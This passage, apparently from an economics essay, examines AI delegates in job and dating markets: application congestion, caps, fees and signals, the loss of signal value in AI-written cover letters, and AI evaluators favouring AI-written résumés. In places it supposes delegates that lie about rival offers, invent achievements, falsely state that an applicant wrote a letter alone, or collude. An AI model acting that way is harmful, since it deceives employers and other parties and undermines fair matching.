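These markets differ from hiring and dating mainly in that the sellers don't care who buys. The restaurants in *Magentic Marketplace* had no preference among customers, and in *Project Swap* people ranked books, not each other. So none of these experiments tests what happens when a delegate finds the right partner but that partner prefers somebody else.

The findings on price bargaining probably carry over best to job markets, because a salary is a price and an employer can exploit a candidate's lowest acceptable figure just as a seller can exploit a buyer's budget. The effect sizes do not carry over, because a difference of a few dollars on a $12 item is weak evidence about a negotiation over a year's pay. It is also unclear which side of a job market would suffer more from a weak delegate. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' experiment, the seller's model mattered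 much more than the buyer's, but a worker selling labour is not in the same position as a shop that knows its wholesale costs.

Dating has no price to bargain over, so a stronger delegate would have to help in other ways, such as finding people sooner or persuading them to meet. Errors about the principal's tastes matter more here. In *Project Swap*, after a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about people, not because they traded badly. In *Project Deal*, one agent judged its principal's taste perfectly but bought him a snowboard he already owned, which he would probably not have done himself.

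Jobs and relationships also continue after the deal. The buyer of a used bicycle may never deal with the seller again, but an employer will soon find out whether a new hire has the experience her delegate described. A faithful delegate therefore has a reason to avoid lies that the other side will discover. It has much less reason to avoid lies about a rival offer or about who was the first choice, which the other side may never discover.

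People can also keep the final decision, as candidates do when Jack & Jill arranges an interview. In Liu's tests, asking the principal for approval took only one turn and made an otherwise unauthorised agreement legitimate. According to the report in 凤凰网, Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent. But approval at the end covers only the offers that reach the principal. It would not help w1 if her delegate had already turned down f1, or if f2's delegate had accepted someone else a few seconds earlier.

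## Why does cheap application congest a market, and what relieves it?

In the early 1990s, American clinical psychologists found their first jobs by telephone on a single day. About 500 employers had just over 2,000 positions to fill between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., and they had to keep each offer open until 4 p.m. unless the candidate turned it down. The rules amounted to deferred acceptance with employers proposing. Roth and Xing (1997) explain in *Turnaround Time and Bottlenecks in Market Clearing* why seven hours was too short for the procedure to finish.

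### Waiting for a rejection

Roth and Xing simulated a market of 200 candidates and 50 employers with four positions each. Each candidate was interested in 20 employers. Making an offer took five minutes and rejecting one took a minute, roughly the times Roth and Xing had observed on a visit to one employer.

The simulated employers made an average of 400 offers in the first hour, 132 in the second and 33 in the fifth. After the first hour, most employers had an offer out for every position and could make no more until a candidate rejected one. Each rejection let an employer make one new offer, which might cause another rejection. After about eight hours, there was usually only one call in progress at a time. The market took an average of 882 offers and more than 18 hours to reach a stable matching.

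When the simulation stopped at seven hours, candidates had to accept the best offer they held. About 17 of the 200 candidates and two of the 50 employers could then take part in a blocking pair. If candidates put off choosing between two similar offers until the deadline, the numbers rose to 40% of candidates and a quarter of employers.

Real employers adapted to the shortage of time. The one that Roth and Xing visited had five positions and a ranked list of 20 candidates. Its directors wanted to avoid candidates who might hold an offer until the deadline and then reject it. They made their first offers to candidates 1, 2, 3, 5 and 12, because 3, 5 and 12 had promised to accept at once. Candidates 1 and 2 went elsewhere, and within 21 minutes the employer had filled its positions with candidates 3, 5, 8, 10 and 12, without ever making candidate 4 an offer.

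AI delegates could largely remove this kind of congestion. In the simulations, the total time grew almost in proportion to the time needed to make and reject an offer. If delegates could do both in six seconds instead of six minutes, the 18 hours would shrink to about 18 minutes. But they would need permission to reject offers without asking, because one principal who takes a night to think delays everyone further down the chain. The psychologists instead solved the problem by moving to a computerised clearinghouse for jobs starting in 1999.

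Faster replies do not help an employer that has more applications than it can read.

### Fifty applications each

Suppose a market has 100 workers and 100 firms. Each firm has time to read 10 applications, and each worker would suit five firms well. Each worker's delegate knows which five and always includes them among its applications. Applications are spread evenly across firms, and a firm that receives more than 10 picks 10 at random to read.

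| Applications sent by each worker | Applications received by each firm | Share the firm reads | Good-fit applications read, per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | All | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | All | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | Half | 2.5 |
| 50 | 50 | One in five | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | One in ten | 0.5 |

When each worker sends five well-chosen applications, firms read them all and every applicant is suitable. If each worker sends 50 instead, only one application in ten is a good fit and firms read only one in five, so the number of good-fit applications they read falls from five per worker to one. Each firm used to find five suitable people by reading five applications, and now it reads ten to find one.

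Every worker would be better off if they all sent five, but none gains by cutting back alone. Suppose an application, once read, leads to an interview 20% of the time if the fit is good and 2% if it is poor. The table shows how many interviews worker w1 can expect.

| | Others send 5 each | Others send 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| w1's delegate sends 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| w1's delegate sends 50 | 1.9 | 0.38 |

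w1 gets almost twice as many interviews if her delegate sends 50 applications, whatever the others do. A faithful delegate therefore sends 50, as long as applying is nearly free. When every delegate sends 50, each worker gets 0.38 interviews instead of one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to escape than the game of chicken between two tough bargainers. In chicken, giving way is the best reply to a tough opponent, but here sending fewer applications is never the best reply.

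The harm is also hard to notice. If everyone sends ten applications and w1's delegate alone raises its number to 50, it takes about 36 readings away from other workers. About 18 of those would have gone to applications that were good fits, whereas all of w1's extra applications are poor ones. But the loss is spread over the 99 other workers, so each loses less than a fifth of one good reading.

### When applying has a cost

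Applicants in Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria (2021), in *Managing Congestion in Matching Markets*, pay a small cost c for each application and value a job at 1. They do not know in advance which jobs suit them. If each application brings an offer with probability p, an applicant who sends m applications on average can expect

1 − e^(−mp) − cm,

where 1 − e^(−mp) is the chance of at least one offer. The best choice of m is (1/p) × ln(p/c). With p = 0.1 and c = 0.01, that is about 23 applications. If the cost falls to 0.001, the best number doubles to 46. Everyone else sends more too, so p falls, which at first makes it worthwhile to send even more.

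Employers in the model pay to screen applicants and cannot tell who has already taken another job. If jobs outnumber applicants and applying is cheap, employers keep choosing people who are no longer available. Screening can then cost them as much as they gain from hiring, and some leave the market.

If applicants outnumber jobs and screening is easy, employers often do well while applicants waste effort competing. With two applicants for every job, that effort leaves applicants as a group with at most 31% of what the jobs are worth to them. This limit holds however easy each application is, because applicants send more applications when applying gets easier.

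The result assumes a market so large that no applicant runs out of vacancies to apply for. In a real market, once every delegate had applied for every job, suitable or not, a further fall in the cost of applying would only save money. Delegates might therefore stop applicants from wasting effort, but they would do so by sending employers as many applications as possible.

### Evidence from job platforms

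Application numbers were already rising quickly before delegates became common. Cui, Dias and Ye cite a New York Times report from June 2025 that applications on LinkedIn had grown by 45% in a year. A firm with just enough capacity to read every application before such a rise could read only 69% of them afterwards. Many people blame generative AI for the increase, but we can't separate its effect from that of a weaker job market using a single growth rate.

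The best causal evidence comes from the employers' side. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports a field experiment in which a large remote-work platform randomly offered some employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. Those employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but they did not make more hires.

*More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier draft, reports that the experiment ran in June and July 2023 and covered 181,962 new employers. About three-quarters of those offered the tool used it, and most of them accepted its draft unedited, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. Posts from employers with access to the tool were about 15% less likely to lead to a hire, which cancelled out the 19% increase in posting.

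Some of the additional posts came from employers who had little intention of hiring and only wanted to see who was available. The posts were also more generic. Without AI, a long and detailed post had usually meant that the employer had spent time on it, and job seekers treated it as a sign of serious interest. The AI drafts were all about the same length, so this sign disappeared. (Cover letters can lose information in a similar way.)

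Posts in the group with access to AI received 106,565 more applications, according to the 2024 draft. Wiles and Horton estimate that job seekers' welfare loss per post was six times the value of the time that employers saved.

That ratio may not apply to other markets. Only 25% of new employers on the platform normally finish their first post, so the tool could add many half-hearted posts. Among employers who had posted before, 92% already finished. The tool also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a current model would probably prompt the employer for missing details instead of filling the post with generalities. But better writing would not stop people from posting jobs they don't intend to fill.

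Other people may stay away from a matching service because it uses AI. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment in which 4,562 job seekers saw different descriptions of how a service would match them with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower when the service disclosed that it used AI than when it said that people did the matching or did not say how the matching was done. The responses were consistent with job seekers expecting AI to change the quality of matches, the information used and the number of competitors. The patterns were strongest among people with a background in science or engineering, who presumably know more about AI.

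Such withdrawals let firms read more of each remaining worker's applications, but they don't make the market work better. If 25 workers left the example market and the other 75 still sent 50 applications each, firms would read 27% of what they received. Each remaining worker would have 1.33 good-fit applications read instead of one. The total would still be 100, so the remaining workers' gain would equal the loss to those who left.

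The essay *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market for contractors. Once every customer had an AI agent, providers received five times as many requests, the response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. If providers had kept answering the same number of requests, the rate would have fallen only to about 10%. They must have answered about a fifth as many as before, so the simulation includes an effect of overload that the example with 100 firms leaves out. The essay illustrates how badly such a market could fail, but the size of the collapse depends on how the simulation sets up the providers.

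### Caps and fees

A platform can limit how many applications each person sends. In Arnosti and colleagues' model, a well-chosen cap brings applicants close to the best possible result when jobs are scarce and applying takes little effort. When jobs are plentiful and employers waste effort on applicants who have already taken other jobs, some cap always makes both sides better off. This cap slightly reduces the number of matches, but each match takes much less effort to find.

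The two sides may still prefer different caps. In every case that Arnosti and colleagues computed, some cap gave each side at least three-quarters of what it would have got from its own ideal cap. They also found that a cap that restrains only less skilled applicants helps more skilled ones, but a cap that restrains only more skilled applicants may attract less skilled ones who had stayed out.

AI delegates make it more important to send the few permitted applications to the right firms. In the example, a cap of five gives each worker five good readings if the delegate picks perfectly, and two if it gets two firms right. Even two is better than the one good reading each worker gets when everyone sends 50 applications. But if delegates chose five firms at random, each worker would get only a quarter of a good reading on average, and the cap would make matters worse. A platform must also count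 applications by principal, because a limit on each delegate would encourage people to run several.

Fees reduce applications too. Arnosti and colleagues show that charging a fee to apply, or making applications take more effort, affects employers the same way a cap does. In their model, applicants never gain from either change unless the platform refunds the fees or the extra effort produces information that makes screening easier. Lowering the wage across the whole market also discourages applications and can produce the same total welfare as a cap, but workers bear the cost.

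This conclusion is too pessimistic if delegates know which jobs suit their principals. Suppose an interview is worth $100 to each worker in the example. When everyone sends 50 applications, a good-fit application is worth $4 to the sender and a poor one 40 cents. A $1 fee would then stop some of the poor applications, but not all of them. If they all disappeared, firms would have time to read everything, and a poor application would be worth $2, so some workers would start sending them again.

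A fee of $3 would keep the poor applications out. Each worker would pay $15 to send five good ones and could expect one interview, worth $100, for a net gain of $85. The gain is $38 when applications are free and everyone sends 50. In Arnosti and colleagues' model, applicants cannot tell good applications from bad ones, so a fee cannot improve their choices in this way.

The fee works less well when people differ in what they can afford. A $3 charge might stop an unemployed worker from sending a good application while a richer one continues to send poor ones. A charge on employers is easier to defend. Wiles suggests that employers could pay ten cents or a dollar to use AI to write a job post, which might deter those with no real interest in hiring. In the simulated contractor market, prices recovered most of the lost welfare, but the simulated customers, unlike real people, had no living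 expenses to cover.

### Signals that run out

A platform can give each applicant a few signals to attach to applications instead of limiting how many they send. In the example, suppose each worker sends 50 applications but may mark two as being of special interest. If delegates spread the marks evenly over good-fit firms, each firm receives two marked applications. It reads those first and then has time for eight of the other 48. On average, 2.5 good-fit firms now read each worker's application, up from one.

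In the American job market for new economists, each candidate can signal interest to two departments. Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle tested the idea in online dating by giving participants a few virtual roses to attach to their proposals. Recipients were more likely to accept a proposal that came with a rose. The effect came mainly from proposals to people less sought-after than the proposer, who might otherwise have doubted that the interest was serious.

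Such a signal is believable because sending it to one recipient means not sending it to another. Without a limit, a faithful delegate could tell all 50 firms that each was its principal's first choice. The psychologists' promises were believable because candidates made them personally in a small profession and would have been embarrassed to break them. A delegate may feel no such embarrassment, so the platform has to count the signals to enforce the limit.

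Even when signals are limited, they may not be truthful, because a rose is most useful where it is most likely to change someone's mind, and that may not be with the person the sender likes most. If w1's favourite firm would read her application anyway, a faithful delegate should send the signal to her second choice. Badly coordinated signals can also do harm. Arnosti and colleagues cite work by Kushnir showing that signals can reduce the number of matches when participants lack information about one another's preferences.

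### When every delegate prefers the same firm

Neither a cap nor a signal helps much if all delegates choose the same targets. Suppose the 100 workers in the example each send only five applications, all to the same five firms. Each of those firms receives 100 applications and reads ten, while the other 95 firms receive none. In total, firms read only 50 of the 500 applications, even though they have time to read 1,000.

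Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, found this kind of crowding in a simulated freight market. Fifty AI agents each had one load to ship every day for 30 days, and chose among 20 carriers with limited space. Each agent ranked three carriers, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with room. The agents ran on small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

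With one set of carriers, between 19 and 38 of the 50 agents put the same carrier first on the opening day, whichever company's model they used. It was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers with a track record. The crowding eased as this carrier turned loads away and raised its price, and in one run its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Across the runs, however, the average price that shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 (in the simulation's units), and their surplus halved.

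Ezaki and colleagues then showed the agents how much space each carrier had left that day. The share of first choices going to the three most popular carriers fell from 46% to 29%, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. Shippers' average surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Some of this gain was new value rather than a transfer from the carriers, because loads that would otherwise have gone unshipped now found space. Mixing the three companies' models, shuffling the list and showing each carrier's popularity had no clear effect, although there were too few runs to rule out a modest one.

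Lengthening the list from 10 carriers to 15 also made choices much more concentrated among agents using OpenAI's and Google's models, mainly because the favourite appeared on more agents' lists. Concentration did not rise among agents using Anthropic's model.

Ezaki and colleagues describe the crowding on the first day as a worst case, because all 50 agents used the same prompt template and differed only in their priorities. Jobs also differ from freight because carriers took any load they had room for, while an employer wants the best applicants, not the earliest. A notice that 300 people have applied for two places should therefore discourage a weak candidate more than a strong one. Delegates would probably need an estimate of their principal's chances, which a platform could calculate from past decisions but may not want to reveal.

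### Coordinating interviews

A platform could go further and decide who interviews with whom. *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Interviews* (Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which workers and firms learn their preferences gradually. In each round, a worker has a few interviews, forms an imperfect impression of each firm and applies to one of them. A central allocator uses everyone's current estimates to arrange the interviews so that no two workers apply to the same firm.

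Two interviews per worker in each round are enough to find the stable matching that workers like best. The workers' total loss from poor matches along the way stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many rounds there are. Without interviews, the best known limits grow with the number of rounds.

This might suit a platform for short freelance jobs, but it is less helpful to someone seeking one permanent position, because the learning takes many rounds with the same participants. The limit on losses grows with the number of workers times the square of the number of firms, which is a million with 100 of each. The allocator must also see everyone's preferences, which gives whoever runs it considerable power.

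Mirfakhar and colleagues also describe versions without an allocator, in which firms publicly announce vacancies. A firm that realises it has been turning away someone it should have accepted can leave its place empty for a round, and the announcement brings that person back. As in the freight market, a small amount of public information about free places largely replaces a coordinator.

### Can AI read the extra applications?

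Employers can use AI too, so they are not limited to screening ten applications. Suppose each firm in the example uses software to read all 50 applications and pass the promising ones to a recruiter, who still has time for ten. The software passes on 80% of good fits and 10% of poor ones. The recruiter then receives four good applications and an average of 4.5 poor ones, and can read them all. Each worker has four good-fit applications read by a recruiter, not far below the five before application numbers rose.

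This is a strong reply to the worry about congestion, because even fairly inaccurate software recovers most of the loss. The reply is weaker if the number of applications keeps growing. When every worker applies to all 100 firms, the software passes on four good applications and 9.5 poor ones per worker. Recruiters don't have time to read them all, so the number of good applications read falls to about three per worker. If the software passed on 30% of poor fits instead of 10%, that number would fall to 2.3 even if each worker sent only 50 applications.

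Some evidence suggests that AI can assess candidates well. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, cites a study by Jabarian and Henkel in which job seekers could get better results when an AI interviewed them than when a person did. But the shopping assistants in *Magentic Marketplace* made worse choices with longer lists of search results, so software that can read every application may not choose well among them.

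Easier screening also helps employers more than applicants. In Arnosti and colleagues' model, it moves the market from a state where employers waste effort to one where applicants compete wastefully for scarce jobs. Kanoria and Saban (2017), in *Facilitating the search for partners on matching platforms*, find that simple restrictions on what participants can see or do may raise welfare even when screening is easy.

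Reading applications faster also doesn't help an employer learn whether a candidate is still available, or give a hiring manager more time for interviews. If the manager can interview only ten candidates, interviewing becomes the bottleneck instead of reading. Candidates' delegates could then congest that stage too by accepting every interview to keep the candidates' options open.

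## What do applications reveal when AI writes and reads them?

Software that can read every application helps an employer only if the applications contain information about the applicants. A cover letter used to contain some even when nobody could check its claims, because a good one took time to write and some people found it easier than others. AI makes cover letters easy for everyone to write, and increasingly it reads them too. In the Netherlands, 94% of firms still screen applicants by CV and 80% by letter, according to Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues (2026), in *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker*.

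### When a letter tells applicants apart

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action that produces nothing useful can still reveal ability, as long as it is harder for less able people. Suppose firm f1 has one job and two applicants. Worker w1 is more able than w2, but the firm doesn't know which is which. The job is worth $200 to whoever gets it. Each applicant can send a standard letter with no effort or spend time tailoring one to the job. The firm prefers a tailored letter, and tosses a coin if both applicants send the same kind.

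Tailoring a letter raises an applicant's chance of getting the job by 50 percentage points, whatever the other applicant does. The chance rises from one half to certainty if the other sends a standard letter, and from zero to one half if the other also tailors. The gain is worth $100, so an applicant tailors if tailoring costs less than that.

| Cost of tailoring for w1 | Cost of tailoring for w2 | Who tailors | Chance that f1 hires w1 |
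|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $160 | w1 only | 100% |
| $20 | $80 | Both | 50% |
| $150 | $150 | Neither | 50% |
| $1 | $1 | Both | 50% |

In the first row, the letter identifies w1 because the $100 gain lies between the two costs. Halving both costs removes the signal, even though w2's cost is still four times w1's. A high cost that is the same for both doesn't identify w1 either.

The last row is the relevant one for delegates. A delegate can tailor a letter for w2 as easily as for w1, and a faithful one will, because the letter improves its principal's chances.

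Applicants save time when this happens, so the loss of information may or may not make the market worse overall. Suppose w1 would be worth $100 more to f1 than w2 would. Hiring the wrong person half the time then costs the firm an average of $50, while the applicants together spend $2 on tailoring instead of $40. The net loss is $12. If w1 were worth only $60 more, there would be a net gain of $8.

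### What employers paid for tailoring

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a written proposal and a price. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

A language model measured tailoring by scoring proposals on nine questions. Five covered how well the proposal addressed the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific questions counted double, and a near-copy of another proposal by the same worker scored zero on them.

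Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers who spent longer on an application usually sent a more tailored one and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers took only about a minute and a half on average between opening the job post and applying, but employers were willing to pay for that effort. The table shows how much more a worker could charge and still have the same chance of getting the job if their score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average).

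| Score | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation on the site | $27.96 | $46.24 |

By 2024, proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored an average of 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. But among these proposals, the more tailored ones tended to come from workers who had spent less time on them. Across the whole later sample, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result, even though scores varied more than before.

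Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT and removed written proposals as a signal. In this simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not win the jobs back by cutting prices. Workers' total gains fell by 4%. Employers' gains stayed about the same, because lower prices made up for weaker hires. The overall loss was only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing.

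These changes come from a simulation of a market where proposals reveal nothing, whereas employers in 2024 still paid some premium for tailored proposals. The results also depend on how ability is measured. Galdin and Silbert had no test scores, so they inferred ability from workers' prices and the effort they put into applications, which means a skilled programmer who put little effort into proposals would count as less able.

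*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found a similar decline on the same site. It used a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap between the distinctive words in a letter and those in the job post. The study covered 5.5 million applications over eight months in 2023, before and after the site launched its AI tool in April. The link between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 51%, and the link with getting a job offer fell by 79%.

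At first, using the tool raised workers' chance of hearing back by about half, from a base of 7%, though this estimate is imprecise. The benefit of having access to the tool faded after two months. Spence's model would predict this fading, because a signal that takes little effort to send helps workers only until employers stop trusting it.

The share of jobs that ended in a hire did not change. This is consistent with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which hires per job fell by only 1.5% and the harm came from changes in who got the work. A stable hiring rate does not rule out that harm. However, the two studies do not independently confirm each other, because they use the same site and cover overlapping kinds of work.

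### Longer letters for permanent jobs

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran an experiment closer to ordinary hiring than one based on 90-second proposals. They gave 137 students at two Dutch universities an hour to write an application letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Only some of the students could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company then graded each letter without knowing whether its writer had been allowed to.

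Access to ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, and the weakest letters improved most. It did not clearly raise the chance of an interview. Recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the writing. Most students asked ChatGPT for help with the motivation section, but this had little effect, and the improvements were mainly in the opening and closing paragraphs. ChatGPT cut grammatical errors by 39% but introduced longer words, which made the letters harder to read. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect on interviews, and the students used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

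In a second experiment, 401 recruiters read a selection of the letters. They did no better than chance at guessing which writers had used ChatGPT. When the researchers told them who had used it, the recruiters rated the best unaided letters more highly and were more likely to invite their writers. So a good letter can still work as a signal if the employer knows that the applicant wrote it alone. The applicant's statement is not enough to establish this, because an AI delegate that writes the letter can also write a false statement that it didn't.

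Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate the loss from worse matches at up to 0.8% in their model of the labour market. Like Galdin and Silbert's 1%, this small total could hide large losses for some applicants.

### When AI makes a letter more revealing

In both markets, AI helped the weakest writers most. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) argue in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that this is not inevitable. Suppose that without AI, an expert's letter scores 7 and a novice's scores 5. If AI adds 1 point for the expert and 3 for the novice, both score 8 and the employer can't tell them apart. If it adds 3 for the expert and 1 for the novice, they score 10 and 6, and the employer can tell them apart more easily than without AI.

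In their model, the quality of a letter is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, boost from AI and random noise. Let V be the variance of expertise among applicants, B the variance of the boost, C the covariance between the two, and N the variance of the noise. Everyone makes the same effort in equilibrium, so effort drops out. The share of the variation in expertise that an employer can infer from the letters is

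(V + C)² / [V × (V + B + 2C + N)].

Without AI, B and C are zero, and letters reveal half of the variation in expertise if V and N are both 1. The table shows what happens when AI is introduced and B is 2.

| Correlation between expertise and boost from AI | Share of variation revealed |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3% |
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 73% |

With these numbers, AI makes letters more revealing only if it favours experts quite strongly, with a correlation above about 0.44 between expertise and the boost it gives. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, letters lose half their value because the employer cannot tell how much help each applicant got.

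Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches for a job or for start-up funding. Each wrote about one field they knew and one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged whether the writers were experts. ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% on average. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more than novices and made the judgements more accurate, possibly because experts knew their industry's English terms and could give ChatGPT better instructions. The evaluators knew which pitches had been written with ChatGPT, which employers usually don't know.

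The result suggests that how a delegate works could affect how much employers learn. A delegate that only polishes prose will help weak writers most, while one that questions its principal closely about past projects might give more help to people with real achievements, since they have more to tell it. None of these experiments tested a delegate that asks such questions, and people with real achievements would lose this advantage if the delegate were willing to invent achievements.

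### How AI evaluators respond to AI writing

Abbas Nejad and colleagues also had ChatGPT grade the students' letters. It gave higher marks to the ones it had helped write, though it wasn't told which those were.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied this tendency with 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI was common. Several language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote their own versions of each résumé and then acted as evaluators. After adjusting for content quality, Xu and colleagues put the major models' bias towards their own versions over human-written ones at 67% to 82%. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, describe this range as the share of comparisons that the model's own version won.

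Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

Both results compare an AI-written résumé with a human-written one, so they do not show that an applicant should use the same model as the employer; a different model might have done just as well. When Xu and colleagues compared the models with one another, DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own résumés over those by LLaMA 3.3, but GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own.

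Pagan and colleagues compared AI models with one another and included no human writing. Eleven models each wrote one cover letter for every candidate in a pool of 500, with 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications out of ten. Because all the models wrote for the same candidates, differences between candidates could not explain differences in the writing models' average scores.

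The evaluators largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters. When they saw only the letters, they scored Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters 0.45 points above average and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run free on a laptop, 0.53 below. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Some models still favoured their own letters, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. The largest such preference was DeepSeek V4 Flash's, at 0.22 points.

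To see whether such gaps could change a shortlist, Pagan and colleagues took the candidates for each job and gave the 25 stronger ones letters by one model and the 25 weaker ones letters by another. In the worst pairing, the difference between models pushed about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. About two of the 25 dropped out even when everyone used the same model. The worst pairing is an extreme case because it requires every stronger candidate to use Llama-3.1-8B and every weaker one to use DeepSeek V3.2.

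Most of the preference came from measurable features of the text. Evaluators rewarded letters that stayed close to the job advertisement and were easy to read. Calling this preference "bias" is slightly harsh, because a letter that addresses the advertisement more closely may be better. Xu and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the content, whereas Pagan and colleagues held only the candidate fixed. Even if the favoured letters are better, an employer who rewards them is learning about the applicant's software.

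### Which delegate should an applicant choose?

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that an applicant who expects AI to read a résumé should use AI to help write it. When other applicants also use AI, Pagan and colleagues' results give the applicant a reason to avoid small, locally run models, but the choice among the rest matters little. In direct comparisons with the CV attached, models that run on a company's servers had average win rates between 47% and 56%, while Llama-3.1-8B won 36% of the time.

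Applicants might gain a small advantage by using the same model as the employer, but they rarely know which model that is. Choosing a delegate built on a model whose output most evaluators score highly is therefore safer than guessing. A provider that serves both sides would not need to guess. Neither approach helps much if a person reads the application. The Dutch recruiters gave ChatGPT's letters better marks, but the letters brought no clear advantage in interviews.

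Poorer applicants are more likely to depend on free models, and they would not find out that they had lost an interview because of the model. Employers can reduce the problem by telling evaluators to ignore where a résumé came from, or by combining their votes with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own writing. When Xu and colleagues tried these measures, the bias against human-written résumés fell by 17% to 63%. An evaluator's neutrality can also depend on which documents it is given. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most sensitive to the choice of writer when given only letters and the least sensitive when also given CVs, so an employer needs to test a model on the same documents it will evaluate in practice.

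### What could replace the letter?

Employers on Freelancer.com have turned to workers' records. The premium for a good reputation rose by 65% in Galdin and Silbert's data. Cui and colleagues found a much smaller shift of about 5% in who heard back from employers in the AI tool's first months. Reviews are harder to fake than letters because previous employers write them, but newcomers have none. Workers who had never had a job on the site sent 21% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's later sample.

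A worker's record is also a poor substitute for the information that letters used to provide. Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in their ability. Employers may be paying more for reputation because they have little other information. They can also use independent checks, such as background checks. Evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments wanted 6% to 9% more of these checks when writers had used ChatGPT.

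Tests measure ability directly, so they don't need to take less able people more effort. But a delegate can complete an unsupervised test. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode about the paper, Cowgill suggests to his interviewers, Benzell and Fradkin, that many tests have too low a ceiling. If good applicants already score near the maximum, AI can only help the others catch up. A more open-ended task would leave experts room to do something better with AI than a novice could. This works as long as the applicant directs the AI. If the delegate does everything, the test measures the delegate's ability, which is useful to the employer only if the new hire will use the same delegate on the job.

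In a live interview the applicant has to answer in person, and AI can make interviews cheap enough to offer to many more people. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes an experiment with 70,000 applicants in which interviews led by an AI voice agent produced 12% more job offers and 18% more job starts than interviews by human recruiters. These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure how well people did the job afterwards. Remote interviews would also lose some of their value if an applicant's AI agent could supply answers while the applicant was speaking.

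Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, which let an employer see the work itself. These suit freelancers better than people who would have to leave a permanent job to take one.

An application fee costs able and less able applicants the same, so it separates them only when combined with a test that able applicants are more likely to pass. Suppose f1 tests everyone who applies, and w1 would get the $200 job 60% of the time and w2 10% of the time. Applying is worth $120 on average to w1 and $20 to w2, so any fee between those amounts keeps w2 out while w1 still applies. Like the $3 fee that kept out poor-fit applications, this fee works only if applicants or their delegates can judge their chances.

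Cover letters have also shown an applicant's interest in a particular job, as Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* points out. Applicants can show that interest with a limited number of preference signals instead, though these reveal little about ability. Galdin and Silbert think AI-written letters can still be useful where workers can find jobs easily, because workers there gain by explaining which kinds of work would suit them, and AI helps them explain it well.

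## Can delegates collude, and who loses?

Delegates can sometimes gain more by acting together than any of them could alone. Workers' delegates can agree on what to tell the clearinghouse, and so can firms' delegates. A worker's delegate can also lie to help a firm. People could do the same, but they would have to find each other, share their preferences and trust one another to keep to the plan. A provider that runs all the delegates involved can skip those steps.

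### When workers collude

When workers propose in deferred acceptance, no worker gains by lying alone. A group of workers who lie together can help some of its members, but Dubins and Freedman (1981) proved in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* that the group cannot get every member a better partner if everyone else tells the truth.

The reason is easiest to see when all the workers join in, there are as many firms as workers, and everyone would accept any partner. The procedure then ends when the last firm without a proposal gets one. Every other worker prefers her own firm to this last one, because otherwise she would already have proposed to it. In any other matching, some worker must still take the last firm, and she gains nothing if she had it before and loses if she didn't.

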